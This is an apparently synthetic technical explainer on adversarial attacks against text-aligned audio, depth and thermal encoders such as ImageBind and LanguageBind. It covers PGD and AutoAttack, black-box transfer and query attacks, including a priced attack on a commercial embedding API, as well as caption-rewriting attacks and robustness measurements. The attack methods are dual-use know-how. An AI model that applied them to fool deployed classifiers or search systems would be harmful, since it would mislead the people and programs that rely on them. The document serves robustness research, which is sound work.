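# Adversarial attacks on audio, depth and thermal encoders aligned to text

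## How audio, depth and thermal inputs are matched to text

An encoder aligned to text is a neural network that turns a recording, depth map or thermal image into an embedding, a vector that a program can compare directly with the embedding of a sentence. Sound search, classification without task-specific training and some chatbots that accept audio use such encoders. An adversarial attack on one of them is a small, deliberate change to the input that moves its embedding towards the wrong sentence. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered a recording of a barking dog so that its embedding moved closer and closer to a text they had chosen, while the clip still sounded much like the original. Programs that used the embedding changed their answers as the similarity rose, and eventually treated the barking as a classical concert.

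Zhang and colleagues call such an input an adversarial illusion. It looks or sounds unchanged to people, but its embedding lies close to that of a target from another modality, or kind of input (text, image, audio, depth, thermal). They did not need to know anything about the downstream programs because they attacked the encoder, and the error carried over to every program that used its output.

### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

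Encoders acquire the match between sounds and sentences through contrastive training. The training set consists of pairs, for instance a recording and its caption. At each step the training program takes a batch of K pairs, computes all the embeddings, scales them to length one, and compares every recording with every caption. The measure is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is simply their dot product: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is for the i-th recording

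$$L_i = \ln\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}\Big) - \frac{s_{ii}}{\tau}$$

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between the i-th recording and the j-th caption, s_ii the recording's similarity to its own caption, and τ a "temperature" that sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. A second term swaps the roles and compares each caption with all the recordings. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageBind*, let training adjust τ from a starting value of 0.07, whereas Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023), in *ImageBind*, fixed it at 0.05 for audio, 0.1 for thermal images and 0.2 for depth.

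Take a batch of three, with τ at 0.07, and look at the barking clip. The cosines are invented for the example.

| Caption | Cosine similarity | exp(cosine/τ) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog barking | 0.30 | 72.7 | 84.4% |
| a classical concert | 0.16 | 9.8 | 11.4% |
| rain on a roof | 0.09 | 3.6 | 4.2% |

The loss for this clip is minus the natural logarithm of the right caption's share, −ln(0.844), or about 0.17. The slope of the loss with respect to the right caption's cosine is −(1 − 0.844)/0.07, or about −2.2. For the concert caption's cosine it is +0.114/0.07, or about +1.6, and for the rain caption's it is about +0.6. A training update therefore moves the clip towards its own caption and away from the others, most strongly from the one it most resembles. The three slopes add up to zero because the loss depends only on the gaps between the cosines, so adding 0.1 to every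 cosine in the table would not change the loss.

Zero-shot classification uses the same comparison with no further training. The user writes a short text for each class, the text encoder turns it into a vector (the text anchor of the class), and the program picks the class whose anchor has the highest cosine with the input. With the three captions as classes, the clip gets the label "a dog barking". If an attacker changes the clip slightly so that the cosines become 0.20, 0.27 and 0.09, the label changes to the concert, although neither of the first two cosines moved by more than 0.11. Cosines this small are realistic. With ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 0.29 between unmodified images and their correct labels, and 0.11 between sounds and theirs.

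Most systems build a class's text anchor by inserting the class name into a set of stock phrases ("a photo of a …") and averaging the results. Girdhar and colleagues kept the photo phrases even for sounds. Zhu and colleagues used "a sound of" for audio and "depth photo" for depth maps, which improved depth results by about one percentage point. They kept "photo" for infrared because changing it made no visible difference. A class can also have several anchors. For example, the "other" class in the scene dataset NYU-D covers 18 kinds of room, and Girdhar and colleagues scored it by the closest of the 18 names.

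### What each encoder is anchored to

All the systems below build on CLIP, the image–text model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs, or on its open counterpart, OpenCLIP. They differ in which parts stay frozen while the new encoders train.

For LanguageBind, Zhu and colleagues froze OpenCLIP's text encoder and trained separate encoders for video, infrared, depth and audio to place their outputs near the embeddings of matching texts. Each of these encoders starts as a copy of OpenCLIP's image encoder, a 24-layer vision transformer that cuts its input into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The paper mainly uses LoRA for tuning, which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each a correction made from two thin matrices. For depth and infrared, the correction has rank 2 (the minimum is 1) and training lasts one pass over the data. Audio uses rank 16 and eight passes, since spectrograms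 look much less like photographs. According to *RLBind* (Lu, 2025), the public thermal encoder is the LoRA version, but the public audio encoder is fully tuned. The LanguageBind thermal encoder is therefore a lightly adjusted image encoder, which may help explain why attacks designed for photographs work on it.

ImageBind instead uses images as the common reference. Girdhar and colleagues froze OpenCLIP's image and text encoders and trained the audio, depth and thermal encoders only on pairs with images. For example, they paired a video's sound with its frames, and a depth map with the colour picture of the same room. Audio can still be matched to text because audio embeddings lie near image embeddings, which lie near text embeddings. Girdhar and colleagues call the resulting ability "emergent" zero-shot classification. It works surprisingly well for an indirect link, scoring 66.9% on ESC-50,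 a test with 50 classes of everyday sounds, though LanguageBind's LoRA version reached 91.8%.

*UniBind* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) freezes existing encoders, such as ImageBind's, adds one trainable linear layer to each, and trains that layer with a contrastive loss against descriptions written by language models. GPT-4 and LLaMA wrote descriptions of each class from its name, and BLIP-2 and LLaMA-Adapter described the individual inputs. For classification, UniBind represents each class by the 50 descriptions whose embeddings lie closest to that of "a photo of a" plus the class name. The class's score is the input's highest cosine similarity to any of the 50, so an input needs to lie close to only one of them. The paper calls the centres formed by these descriptions "modality-agnostic", but they are text embeddings. UniBind covers audio and thermal images but has no depth encoder.

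AudioCLIP uses a different method to add sound to CLIP. Girdhar and colleagues note that its training used class names from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled video clips, as the text for the sounds. Zhang and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning a smaller CLIP on audiovisual data, which merges the audio, image and text spaces. CLAP aligns audio with text directly, without images.

If "text-anchored" means that an encoder learns to place its outputs near fixed embeddings of matching texts, LanguageBind clearly qualifies. UniBind qualifies only in its last layer, because the layers beneath it come from an encoder trained on something else. AudioCLIP learned from text, but its text embeddings were not fixed during training. ImageBind's text encoder was also frozen, but the model is image-anchored because its audio encoder was never trained against text. These differences matter when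 interpreting attack results, because authors often group "Bind-style" models together.

A more recent depth encoder also passes the strict test. In *DeepSight*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained it to align with CLIP's frozen text encoder on 118,000 captioned depth maps, using LanguageBind's depth encoder to choose the best caption for each map. They then connected it to Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about distances and objects. The encoder takes a second input channel that marks where objects are, which is set to one everywhere at inference. DeepSight is a research model with no sign of wide use so far. The robustness studies of 2025 tested only older systems. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, tested ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind, and Lu tested LanguageBind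 alone.

### Where the training data came from

Depth and thermal cameras are rare compared with phones, and few large collections of captioned depth or thermal images exist. Zhu and colleagues therefore generated the data. They took key frames from short videos and ran two image models on them. GLPN estimates depth from a single colour picture, and sRGB-TIR translates a colour picture into a plausible infrared one. The resulting dataset, VIDAL-10M, pairs text with depth, infrared and video (3 million pairs each) and with audio (1 million pairs). The audio is real and comes from sites such as Freesound, but much of the text is synthetic. Besides titles and hashtags, the text includes captions that one model wrote for the frames and another wrote for the videos. ChatGPT then polished the video captions.

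So LanguageBind's depth and thermal encoders learned from images that did not come from depth or thermal sensors. PKU-YuanGroup, the Peking University group that maintains the project, announced in December 2023 that it had expanded the depth and thermal sets to 10 million each, but the depth training command published in its *TRAIN AND VALIDATE* still lists 3.02 million samples. GLPN also produced DeepSight's training maps, from photographs in the COCO dataset.

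ImageBind had far less depth and thermal data, but that data was measured with sensors. Its depth encoder trained on about 5,000 pairs from SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor scenes. Its thermal encoder trained on 12,025 pairs from LLVIP, a set of street scenes filmed at night with side-by-side colour and infrared cameras. For audio, ImageBind used about 2 million AudioSet videos.

The depth and thermal benchmarks both use data from real sensors. On NYU-D's ten room types, LanguageBind scores 65.1% and ImageBind 54.0%. On LLVIP, where the task is to tell a pedestrian from a piece of street, they score 87.2% and 63.4%. The generated data and the text anchor probably don't explain all of LanguageBind's lead. ImageBind's thermal score was low even though it had trained on LLVIP's own thermal images, and guessing gives about 50%. OpenCLIP's image encoder, with no thermal training, reached 82.2%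 when Zhu and colleagues gave it the thermal crops as if they were photographs. Most of LanguageBind's thermal score therefore seems to come from pretraining on photographs. On depth, the same image encoder scored 45.4%, so the additional training contributed more there.

A depth map estimated from a photograph contains no information that was not in the photograph, and it lacks the holes and noise of a map measured by a sensor. The clean accuracies above do not show whether an encoder trained on estimated maps is easier to fool than one trained on measured maps.

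### From sensor to encoder

A microphone records sound as a waveform, a series of pressure values. Girdhar and colleagues sample it 16,000 times a second and slide a 25-millisecond window (400 samples) along it in 10-millisecond steps. At each step they compute the energy in each of 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which separates low pitches more finely than high ones, roughly as human hearing does. The logarithms of these energies form a table called a log-mel spectrogram. Two seconds of sound become a table of 128 by 200 values, which a vision transformer reads like a picture. A five-second clip from ESC-50 yields three such tables.

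LanguageBind processes audio in ten-second segments. It repeats a shorter clip and pads the rest with zeros, so a four-second clip appears twice, followed by two seconds of padding. From a longer recording it samples three segments, from the beginning, middle and end. Because the encoder was originally built for colour images, LanguageBind also copies a single spectrogram into three channels, in place of an image's red, green and blue. AudioCLIP uses none of these steps and, in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, took the waveform directly as a time series.

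Depth encoders differ in the physical quantity they take as input. Girdhar and colleagues fill gaps in the sensor's map, then convert depth to disparity, which falls as distance grows, and feed it in as one channel. Disparity worked better than absolute depth and the other encodings they tried. LanguageBind uses distance instead. Its script *process_depth.py* divides the stored values by 1,000 to convert millimetres to metres, raises anything below one centimetre to one centimetre, caps values at a set maximum, and divides by that maximum. The published training command sets the maximum to 10 metres, so a chair at 2.5 metres becomes 0.25, and walls at 10 and 14 metres both become 1.0. If the user sets no maximum, the script divides by the largest value in the image, so the same chair at the same distance can get different values in different images. The script then copies the map into three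 channels, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels, and normalises it with the mean and spread of the colours in CLIP's training images.

**Heat.** A thermal camera like the one used for LLVIP records infrared radiation at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres and outputs one brightness value per pixel. ImageBind uses this as a one-channel image because thermal sensors deliver their data in that form. LanguageBind copies it into three channels, as it does with depth.

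After copying, input from a real depth or thermal camera always has three identical channels. An attacker who alters the input after this step can change each channel separately, creating inputs that no such camera could produce. An attacker can also edit a spectrogram cell by cell without checking whether any sound could produce the result. Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind's audio encoder by treating the spectrogram's decibel levels as pixels, and attacked AudioCLIP by altering the time series.

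### Perturbations, budgets and the standard attacks

An adversarial perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. Liao and colleagues count an altered input x′ as a successful adversarial example if it meets two conditions: the class with the highest cosine is no longer the correct one, and

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. The bound ε is the perturbation budget. When values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel at once by up to 8 of the 255 grey levels. A one-channel image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, and the attacker can change each one independently. The equivalent of 8/255 in metres, degrees or decibels depends on the scaling just described.

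The attack is untargeted if any wrong class counts as success, and targeted if the attacker wants the input to match a particular text, as in the concert example. For a targeted attack, Zhang and colleagues minimise 1 − cos(input embedding, target embedding), which does not involve classes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic method for both. It runs as follows.

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
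2. Compute the loss. An untargeted attacker wants it to rise for the correct class; a targeted attacker wants the distance to the chosen text to fall.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value of the input, by the same backpropagation that training uses for the weights.
4. Keep only the sign of each component, and move each value by a small fixed step α in the helpful direction.
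5. Project: set any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid range back into it.
6. Repeat from step 2.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at grey level 100 and increases every round reaches 108 after four rounds. A fifth round would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. Zhang and colleagues ran 7,500 rounds for their strongest attacks, many more than a pixel needs to reach this limit. The other rounds are used to find the right combination of pixel increases and decreases.

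PGD can overestimate an encoder's robustness, because a badly chosen step size α makes the attack fail. APGD, a version that adjusts the step size automatically, starts with large steps and adds momentum from earlier ones. At fixed checkpoints, it tests whether the loss is still improving. If not, it halves the step size and resumes from the best input found so far.

AutoAttack combines four attacks because an input that resists one may still be vulnerable to another. Liao and colleagues list them as APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, FAB, and Square. DLR takes the difference between the scores of the correct class and a competitor, then divides it by the spread among the top scores, so that rescaling all the scores cannot make the gradient vanish. FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the input across the boundary into another class.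 Square uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the input and keeps the changes that help the attack. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The DLR and FAB attacks in this suite are called "targeted" because they try particular wrong classes in turn, but success with any of those classes counts, so AutoAttack measures untargeted robustness.

The suite was developed around image tests with ten or more classes. The divisor in DLR uses the third-highest score, and the targeted form also uses the fourth. The thermal benchmark LLVIP has only two classes, so the standard DLR attack is undefined on it, and an evaluation has to rely on the other three attacks or on some modification.

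### What the attacker can see

Steps 2 and 3 of PGD require the encoder's parameters. An attacker who has them has white-box access to the encoder. The developers of ImageBind, AudioCLIP and LanguageBind have published the weights, so anyone with an internet connection can get this access. The attacker may not have the same access to the system built on the encoder. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed that their attacker knew nothing about the downstream programs.

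In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the encoder's parameters. One option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker crafts the input on a substitute encoder and hopes that it also fools the real one. Zhang and colleagues optimised against several substitutes at once to make this more likely. The attacker can also query the real encoder and learn from its answers. For this, Zhang and colleagues adapted the Square attack and allowed up to 100,000 queries per input. Their version rewards closeness to the target text and penalises closeness to a list of other texts. They also combined the two methods by starting the query search from an input prepared on the substitutes, and used this hybrid against Titan, an embedding model that Amazon sells only through an online interface. At Amazon's price per query, the hybrid attack cost about $108 per hundred images.

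## Why small changes can break the match with text

The size of the change needed to make an encoder mislabel an input depends on how much higher the input's cosine similarity is to the correct text anchor than to any other, and on how quickly that gap shrinks as the input changes. Most explanations that researchers have proposed for these encoders' weakness concern only one of these factors.

### The gap and the sensitivity

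Write f(x) for the embedding of an input x, t_y for the right anchor and t_j for a wrong one, all scaled to length one. The gap between the two anchors, as seen from this input, is

$$m_j(x) = \cos(f(x), t_y) - \cos(f(x), t_j) = f(x)\cdot(t_y - t_j)$$

The classifier is right as long as this number is positive for every wrong class j. Now let an attacker add a small change δ to the input. To first order, the gap becomes

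$$m_j(x+\delta) \approx m_j(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial m_j}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

where the sum runs over every value in the input. To shrink the gap as fast as the ℓ∞ limit allows, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, against the sign of its slope. Each term then lowers the gap by ε times the absolute slope, and together they lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The input flips to class j when

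$$\epsilon\,\lVert \nabla m_j(x) \rVert_1 > m_j(x)$$

Dividing the gap by the ℓ1 norm gives the budget at which a particular wrong anchor overtakes the right one. The smallest such budget over all the wrong classes is enough to change the predicted class. The nearest wrong anchor usually has the smallest budget, but a more distant one can have a smaller budget if the input is more sensitive in its direction.

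The sum has so many terms that it can be large even when each term is tiny. Take a one-channel thermal image of 224 by 224 pixels with a gap of 0.14 (the barking clip's lead over the concert caption) and a budget of 8/255. The attacker closes the gap if the average absolute slope exceeds 0.14 / (50,176 × 8/255), or about 0.00009. At that slope, turning one pixel from black to white would change the gap by less than one ten-thousandth. An encoder that withstands random noise can still fail under an attack of the same size, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel. If all the slopes are equally steep and each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is smaller than the attacker's by a factor of √50,176, or 224.

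Similar class names do not necessarily make a classifier fragile, even though their anchors produce nearly equal cosines. The difference t_y − t_j appears in both the gap and the gradient, so halving it without changing its direction halves both sides of the inequality and leaves the critical budget unchanged.

All this holds only for small changes. Larger changes alter the slopes, so PGD recomputes the gradient in every round.

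### A worked example with ImageBind

Zhang and colleagues published average cosines for ImageBind that let us estimate both quantities. They paired each input with a randomly chosen text and pushed the input's embedding towards that text. The table shows the results for the smallest budget they tried on each kind of input. The gaps and rises are calculated from the unrounded cosines.

| Input | Cosine with matching text | Cosine with target text, before attack | Gap | Budget | Cosine with target text, after attack | Rise |
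|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.288 | 0.089 | 0.199 | 1/255 | 0.574 | 0.485 |
| Thermal images | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 1/255 | 0.068 | 0.015 |
| Sounds, class labels | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0.098 | 0.005 | 0.109 | 0.098 |
| Sounds, captions | 0.214 | 0.025 | 0.189 | 0.005 | 0.126 | 0.102 |

A small gap does not by itself predict weakness, because an attack's success also depends on how much it raises the similarity to the target. The gap for thermal images is about 9 times smaller than for photographs, but the same budget raises their similarity to the target about 33 times less. The rise is therefore about two thirds of the gap for thermal images, compared with 2.4 times the gap for photographs. The results fit these ratios. At 1/255, the attack put 93% of photographs into the target class, while the share of thermal images with the wrong label only went from 32% to 39%.

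The gap still matters when sensitivity stays the same. The two audio rows come close to testing this because they share an encoder, a scale and a budget, and their rises are almost equal. The gap is nearly twice as large for captions as for bare class labels, and the attack succeeded on 1% of the captions, compared with 13% of the labels. The two tests also used different lists of candidate texts, which may explain part of the difference. The audio budgets apply to spectrogram values, so these rises don't show whether sounds are more or less sensitive than photographs.

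These figures are averages over 100 inputs, but an attacker has to overcome the gap for each input individually. On thermal images, the cosines with the right and wrong labels have standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.02, both at least as large as the average gap. ImageBind gave 32% of the thermal images the wrong label before any attack, so the gap for those images was already negative.

For photographs, the average also leaves out how close the nearest wrong label is. The 0.089 is the cosine with a random wrong label, but the right label must score higher than all the wrong ones. Suppose the cosines of the wrong labels are normally distributed around 0.089 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the spread that Zhang and colleagues report. With 1,000 classes, the highest wrong label would then score about 0.25, and the right label would lead by about 0.04 instead of 0.20. This rough estimate suggests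 that the real margins of photographs and thermal images differ by much less than a factor of 9. Thermal images have only one wrong label, so their figure needs no such correction.

The table shows how much the similarity to the wrong label rose, but the gap also depends on the similarity to the right label, which the attack can change. Zhang and colleagues did not publish that change. At 4/255, the thermal images' average cosine with the wrong label reached 0.165, more than twice their usual cosine with the right one, yet 13% of the images kept the right label. The attack probably raised both cosines in those images.

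The advantage of thermal images also fades quickly. Going from 1/255 to 4/255 multiplies the rise by 1.6 for photographs, which are approaching the ceiling of 1, and by 7.7 for thermal images. The ratio between the two rises drops from 33 to 7, and at 8/255 it is below 4. By then every thermal image in the test had flipped, which a first-order estimate made at 1/255 would not have predicted.

### Why thermal images moved less

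Zhang and colleagues noticed that thermal images ended up less similar to the target than photographs did at every budget. They offered two conjectures, which the paper does not test. Thermal images start out less similar to the target, which might mean they are less susceptible. They also have one channel where photographs have three, so the attacker has fewer values to change.

The low starting point is a weak explanation. Sounds start even lower, at 0.011, yet the attack raised them to 0.78 at a budget of 0.05 and to 0.91 at the largest budget. The scales differ, but the low start did not prevent this rise. The condition for a flip also involves only the gap and its slopes, not the starting level.

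The number of channels enters the formula because the ℓ1 norm has one term per value. If all slopes were equally steep, three channels would give three times the shift of one, which would account for a factor of 3 out of the 33 seen at 1/255.

Even the factor of 3 is not certain. Suppose the slopes for red, green and blue at one pixel are 2, 2 and −1, in some small unit. An attacker who can change each colour separately gains 5 per unit of budget, and one who has to change all three together gains 3. If the slopes are 2, 2 and 1, both gain 5. An attacker confined to one channel is therefore at a disadvantage only where the slopes have opposite signs. One could measure this loss by attacking ordinary photographs with a grey perturbation, identical in all three channels, and comparing the result with the usual attack. For LanguageBind, which copies a thermal image into three channels, the comparison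 would also indicate how much an attacker gains by acting after the copying instead of before it.

### Fixed text anchors

Anyone can compute the anchors that these systems use, because the text encoders are public and class names are easy to guess. This helps an attacker to aim, but neither side of the inequality depends on what the attacker knows. Liao and colleagues describe a frozen encoder with fixed class centres as a fixed classifier. That description also fits any ordinary image classifier in use, which has one unchanging output vector per class.

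AudioCLIP's audio encoder was easy to attack even though its text embeddings moved during training, so the weakness does not require a frozen text encoder. An attacker who wants any wrong answer, rather than a specific one, does not need anchors. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier attacks on contrastively trained encoders that only pushed an input's embedding away from its original position. None of these studies compared fixed anchors with secret or changing ones, so they don't show how much fixed anchors contribute to the weakness.

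Lu suspects the text anchors for another reason. The RLBind paper cites *Enhance Modality Robustness in Text-Centric Multimodal Alignment with Adversarial Prompting* (Tsai, Yen and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that anchoring diverse modalities to text undermines robustness. Tsai and colleagues study a different design, which converts every input into written descriptions. GPT-4-Vision captions the images, a simple rule turns table columns into sentences, and a language model merges and expands the results. A transformer then reads the text and predicts, for example, how soon someone will adopt a pet from a shelter. The system never compares an embedding of a sensor input with a text anchor, and the study uses text, images and tables but no audio, depth or thermal data.

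The concern that motivated the work is also specific to that design, because captioning models tend to write similar captions for different pictures and so lose information before it reaches the predictor. LanguageBind has no captioning step between the sensor and the embedding, although its training data included machine-written captions. The work tested random noise, dropped words and columns, reordered inputs and missing inputs, but no worst-case changes computed from gradients.

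The results also give the claim little support. The abstract warns that text-centric methods can compromise robustness, but on the pet adoption data, plain conversion to text, with no added robustness training, beat the alternatives that skip the conversion. With some inputs missing, it reached 36.2% accuracy, against 30.2% to 33.0% for two multimodal language models and three classifiers with conventional robust training. With the inputs reordered, it reached 38.6%, against 29.6% to 37.4%. On rental prices with missing inputs, one of the three classifiers did very slightly better than plain conversion.

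### The modality gap

Even matching pairs in ImageBind have average cosines far below 1. Part of the reason is that encoders of this kind place images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, a pattern known as the modality gap. (It is a distance between two kinds of input, and should not be confused with the gap m_j between two anchors.)

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain how it arises. Before training, each encoder's outputs form a tight cluster, and the two clusters lie far apart. They checked this on 50 random initialisations of CLIP. Contrastive training then pulls each caption towards its own image and pushes it away from the others, in proportion to the shares shown in the table for the barking clip. Each image's shares always add up to 1 across all captions, but a caption's shares across all images can add up to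 more or less than 1. For captions nearest the image cluster, the total is more than 1, so the push outweighs the pull and they move away from the images. For captions farthest away, the total is less than 1, and they move closer. So each cluster flattens along the line between the two.

Later in training, the totals settle near 1, and the push and pull cancel along the line between the clusters. Training then brings matching pairs together in every other direction but leaves the distance between the clusters unchanged. This barely raises the loss, which depends only on how close a caption is to its image compared with competing captions.

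Chowers and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, the modality gap makes the match with text less robust to noise in the text embeddings. Let y be an image's embedding measured from the midpoint between two caption embeddings. Independent noise of variance σ² in every coordinate of the caption embeddings adds a random error with variance 2σ²‖y‖² to the difference between their scores. The modality gap makes y longer without increasing the correct caption's lead in score. For example, if y has a component of 0.8 along the gap and 0.6 perpendicular to it, its length is 1. Moving the captions across the full gap shortens y to 0.6, which cuts the standard deviation of the error by 40% and leaves the lead unchanged.

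In experiments on CLIP-type models, researchers moved the text embeddings towards the image embeddings to narrow the gap between them. They then added Gaussian noise to the text embeddings, rounded them to a few levels, or reworded the answers to questions about pictures. The models became steadier as the gap closed, which in the rewording test meant they were more accurate. Accuracy without noise stayed the same.

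An attack on a recording or a thermal image moves the input's embedding while the text embeddings stay fixed. The repair that Chowers and colleagues propose adds the same vector to every text embedding, at right angles to all the differences between texts. Those differences, t_y − t_j, therefore stay the same, and so do the gap m_j and its gradient. One of the paper's theorems leads to the same conclusion, since it shows that the shift leaves the nearest text unchanged for any embedding of the other modality, including that of an attacked recording. If an attack has made the barking clip match the text for a concert, the clip will still match that text after the repair.

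This means the repair, at least in its exact form, cannot protect against changed inputs. An encoder trained without a modality gap from the start might have gentler slopes, but that is a conjecture, and Chowers and colleagues tested only image–text models. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks easily cross the gap. At 16/255, attacked photographs reached an average cosine of 0.96 with the chosen text, far closer than unaltered photographs come to their own captions. The image encoder can evidently produce vectors in the texts' region, though it does not do so for ordinary photographs.

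### Training data, indirect alignment and inherited weights

Scarce training data may make thermal and depth encoders easier to attack. Lu lists it among the difficulties of aligning sensors with language, but doesn't test whether it has this effect. A shortage of pairs could well narrow the gap, since an encoder that has seen few thermal images will distinguish people from streets poorly. Its effect on sensitivity is harder to guess. ImageBind's thermal encoder learned from a tiny fraction of the pairs its image encoder saw, yet it was far less sensitive at 1/255.

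Low sensitivity can also be a flaw. An encoder that gave every thermal image the same vector would have a gradient of zero and would be useless. Some of the thermal encoder's steadiness may mean that it responds weakly to everything. The two encoders also differ in channels and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of data.

LanguageBind learned from depth and thermal images that other models had generated, which raises the separate question of whether training on synthetic data affects an encoder's vulnerability to attack. A fair test would train the same depth encoder twice, once on measured maps and once on estimated ones, and attack both versions with the same sensor data. Lu, Liao and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues did not run this test or attack any depth encoder.

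The indirect link between sound and text in ImageBind may also explain why its audio encoder is fragile. If so, an encoder trained on sounds and texts together should resist attacks better. AudioCLIP is such an encoder, yet at a budget of 0.005 its average cosine with the target rose from 0.051 to 0.344, three times ImageBind's rise. This result does not support the explanation, but it does not refute it either, because the two attacks are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues altered the waveform for AudioCLIP and the spectrogram for ImageBind, so the same budget allows different amounts of change, and the two models also have different architectures.

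ImageBind's gap for sounds is half its gap for photographs when the anchors are class labels, but almost as wide when they are full captions. The indirect link might have narrowed the gap for sounds, but wording may explain much of the difference seen with class labels. Zhang and colleagues embedded the sound labels as bare words, while they put the photograph labels in phrases such as "A photo of a …".

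LanguageBind's encoders began as copies of an image encoder and may have inherited its sensitivity to certain small changes. There is some indirect evidence for this from photographs, where perturbations carried over readily between ImageBind and the OpenCLIP transformer it builds on, but almost never between a transformer and a ResNet, an older type of network. Encoders with related weights therefore seem to share weaknesses, but these tests used only photographs. A direct test would compute a perturbation for a thermal image on OpenCLIP's image encoder, then feed the perturbed image to LanguageBind's thermal encoder.

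In Liao and colleagues' figures for UniBind at 2/255, audio lost a smaller share of its accuracy than photographs did. The researchers still describe audio and point clouds (sets of 3D points from a scanner) as especially vulnerable. The audio figures do not support the idea that distance from photographs is the problem, which that description might suggest.

### Captions rewritten to beat the original

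The match with text can also fail when only the caption changes. In *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025) had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrite the captions of photographs, videos and recordings. One photograph shows a baby on a bed reaching for the keys of a laptop. The rewritten caption has the baby "accidentally typing an email". In CLIP, the original caption had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with the photograph, and the rewritten one had 0.37.

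A rewrite counted as a success only if it met four conditions. The encoder had to score it higher than the original. Several language models that test whether one sentence follows from another had to agree that the new caption did not follow from the old one, which excluded paraphrases. The number of edits had to be less than half the average caption length in the dataset. Finally, the rewrite had to follow the instructions, which ruled out shortcuts such as inserting "not".

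Ahn and colleagues first used the language model as it was, then trained it on its own successful rewrites. The model wrote 64 rewrites of each training caption, and the researchers chose successful ones with varied edits. The table gives the percentage of captions for which the attack met all four conditions.

| Attack | CLIP, photographs | LanguageBind, video | LanguageBind, audio |
|---|---|---|---|
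| One attempt, no extra training | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Best of four, no extra training | 19.2 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| Best of four, after training | 42.1 | 45.6 | 52.9 |

This attack leaves the recording unchanged, so ε is zero. For about half of the recordings, four attempts were enough to find a text with a negative gap to the original caption. The attacker needs only the encoder's output embeddings, not its gradients. Across four image–text models, rewrites selected to attack one model also worked against another in 18% to 29% of cases.

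Encoders aligned to text can register which things a caption names but miss how they relate, so "a bed is sitting on a baby" may score higher than the correct description. This weakness seems different from sensitivity to pixel changes. It matters most for systems that search free text, where an attacker may be able to add captions. An attacker can't choose the wording when a classifier uses a fixed list of labels.

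The success rates probably include some captions that are true of the recording, since a caption can add a correct detail that the original left out and so not follow from it. Five people checked 50 of the video examples and largely agreed with the automatic verdicts, but the audio examples had no such check. The higher rate for audio is also hard to interpret, because the three columns differ in dataset and caption length, and the first uses a different encoder. Ahn and colleagues did not try the attack on depth or thermal encoders.

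## Untargeted tests: how far accuracy falls in each modality

Each correctly classified input has a critical budget, the smallest perturbation size at which the input can match a wrong text anchor better than the correct one. Accuracy under an untargeted attack at a given ε is the share of all inputs that are classified correctly before the attack and have a critical budget above ε. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would cause an error, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true share.

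In May 2025, Liao and colleagues measured this share for UniBind, ImageBind and LanguageBind at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They used eight datasets: two of photographs (ImageNet-1K and Places365), two of video (MSR-VTT and UCF-101), and one each of thermal images (LLVIP), sounds (ESC-50), point clouds (ModelNet40) and recordings from event cameras (N-ImageNet), which record brightness changes at each pixel instead of whole frames. They drew 2,000 test inputs from each dataset with 1,000 classes and 1,000 inputs from each of the others. They ran all four AutoAttack methods on every dataset except the thermal images, where they ran only two.

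The table shows the percentage of inputs classified correctly. The photographs come from ImageNet-1K and the videos from MSR-VTT. ImageBind has no video row because Liao and colleagues list video as unsupported for it. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the fraction of clean accuracy lost at the smallest budget.

| Encoder | Input | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Lost at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
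| UniBind | Photographs | 82.9 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 95% |
| UniBind | Video | 34.7 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 13.7 | 51% |
| UniBind | Thermal images | 72.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 88% |
| UniBind | Sounds | 70.6 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 89% |
| ImageBind | Photographs | 73.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 96% |
| ImageBind | Thermal images | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 15.4 | 78% |
| ImageBind | Sounds | 57.1 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 88% |
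| LanguageBind | Photographs | 75.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 91% |
| LanguageBind | Video | 43.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99% |
| LanguageBind | Thermal images | 80.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 73% |
| LanguageBind | Sounds | 94.7 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 88% |

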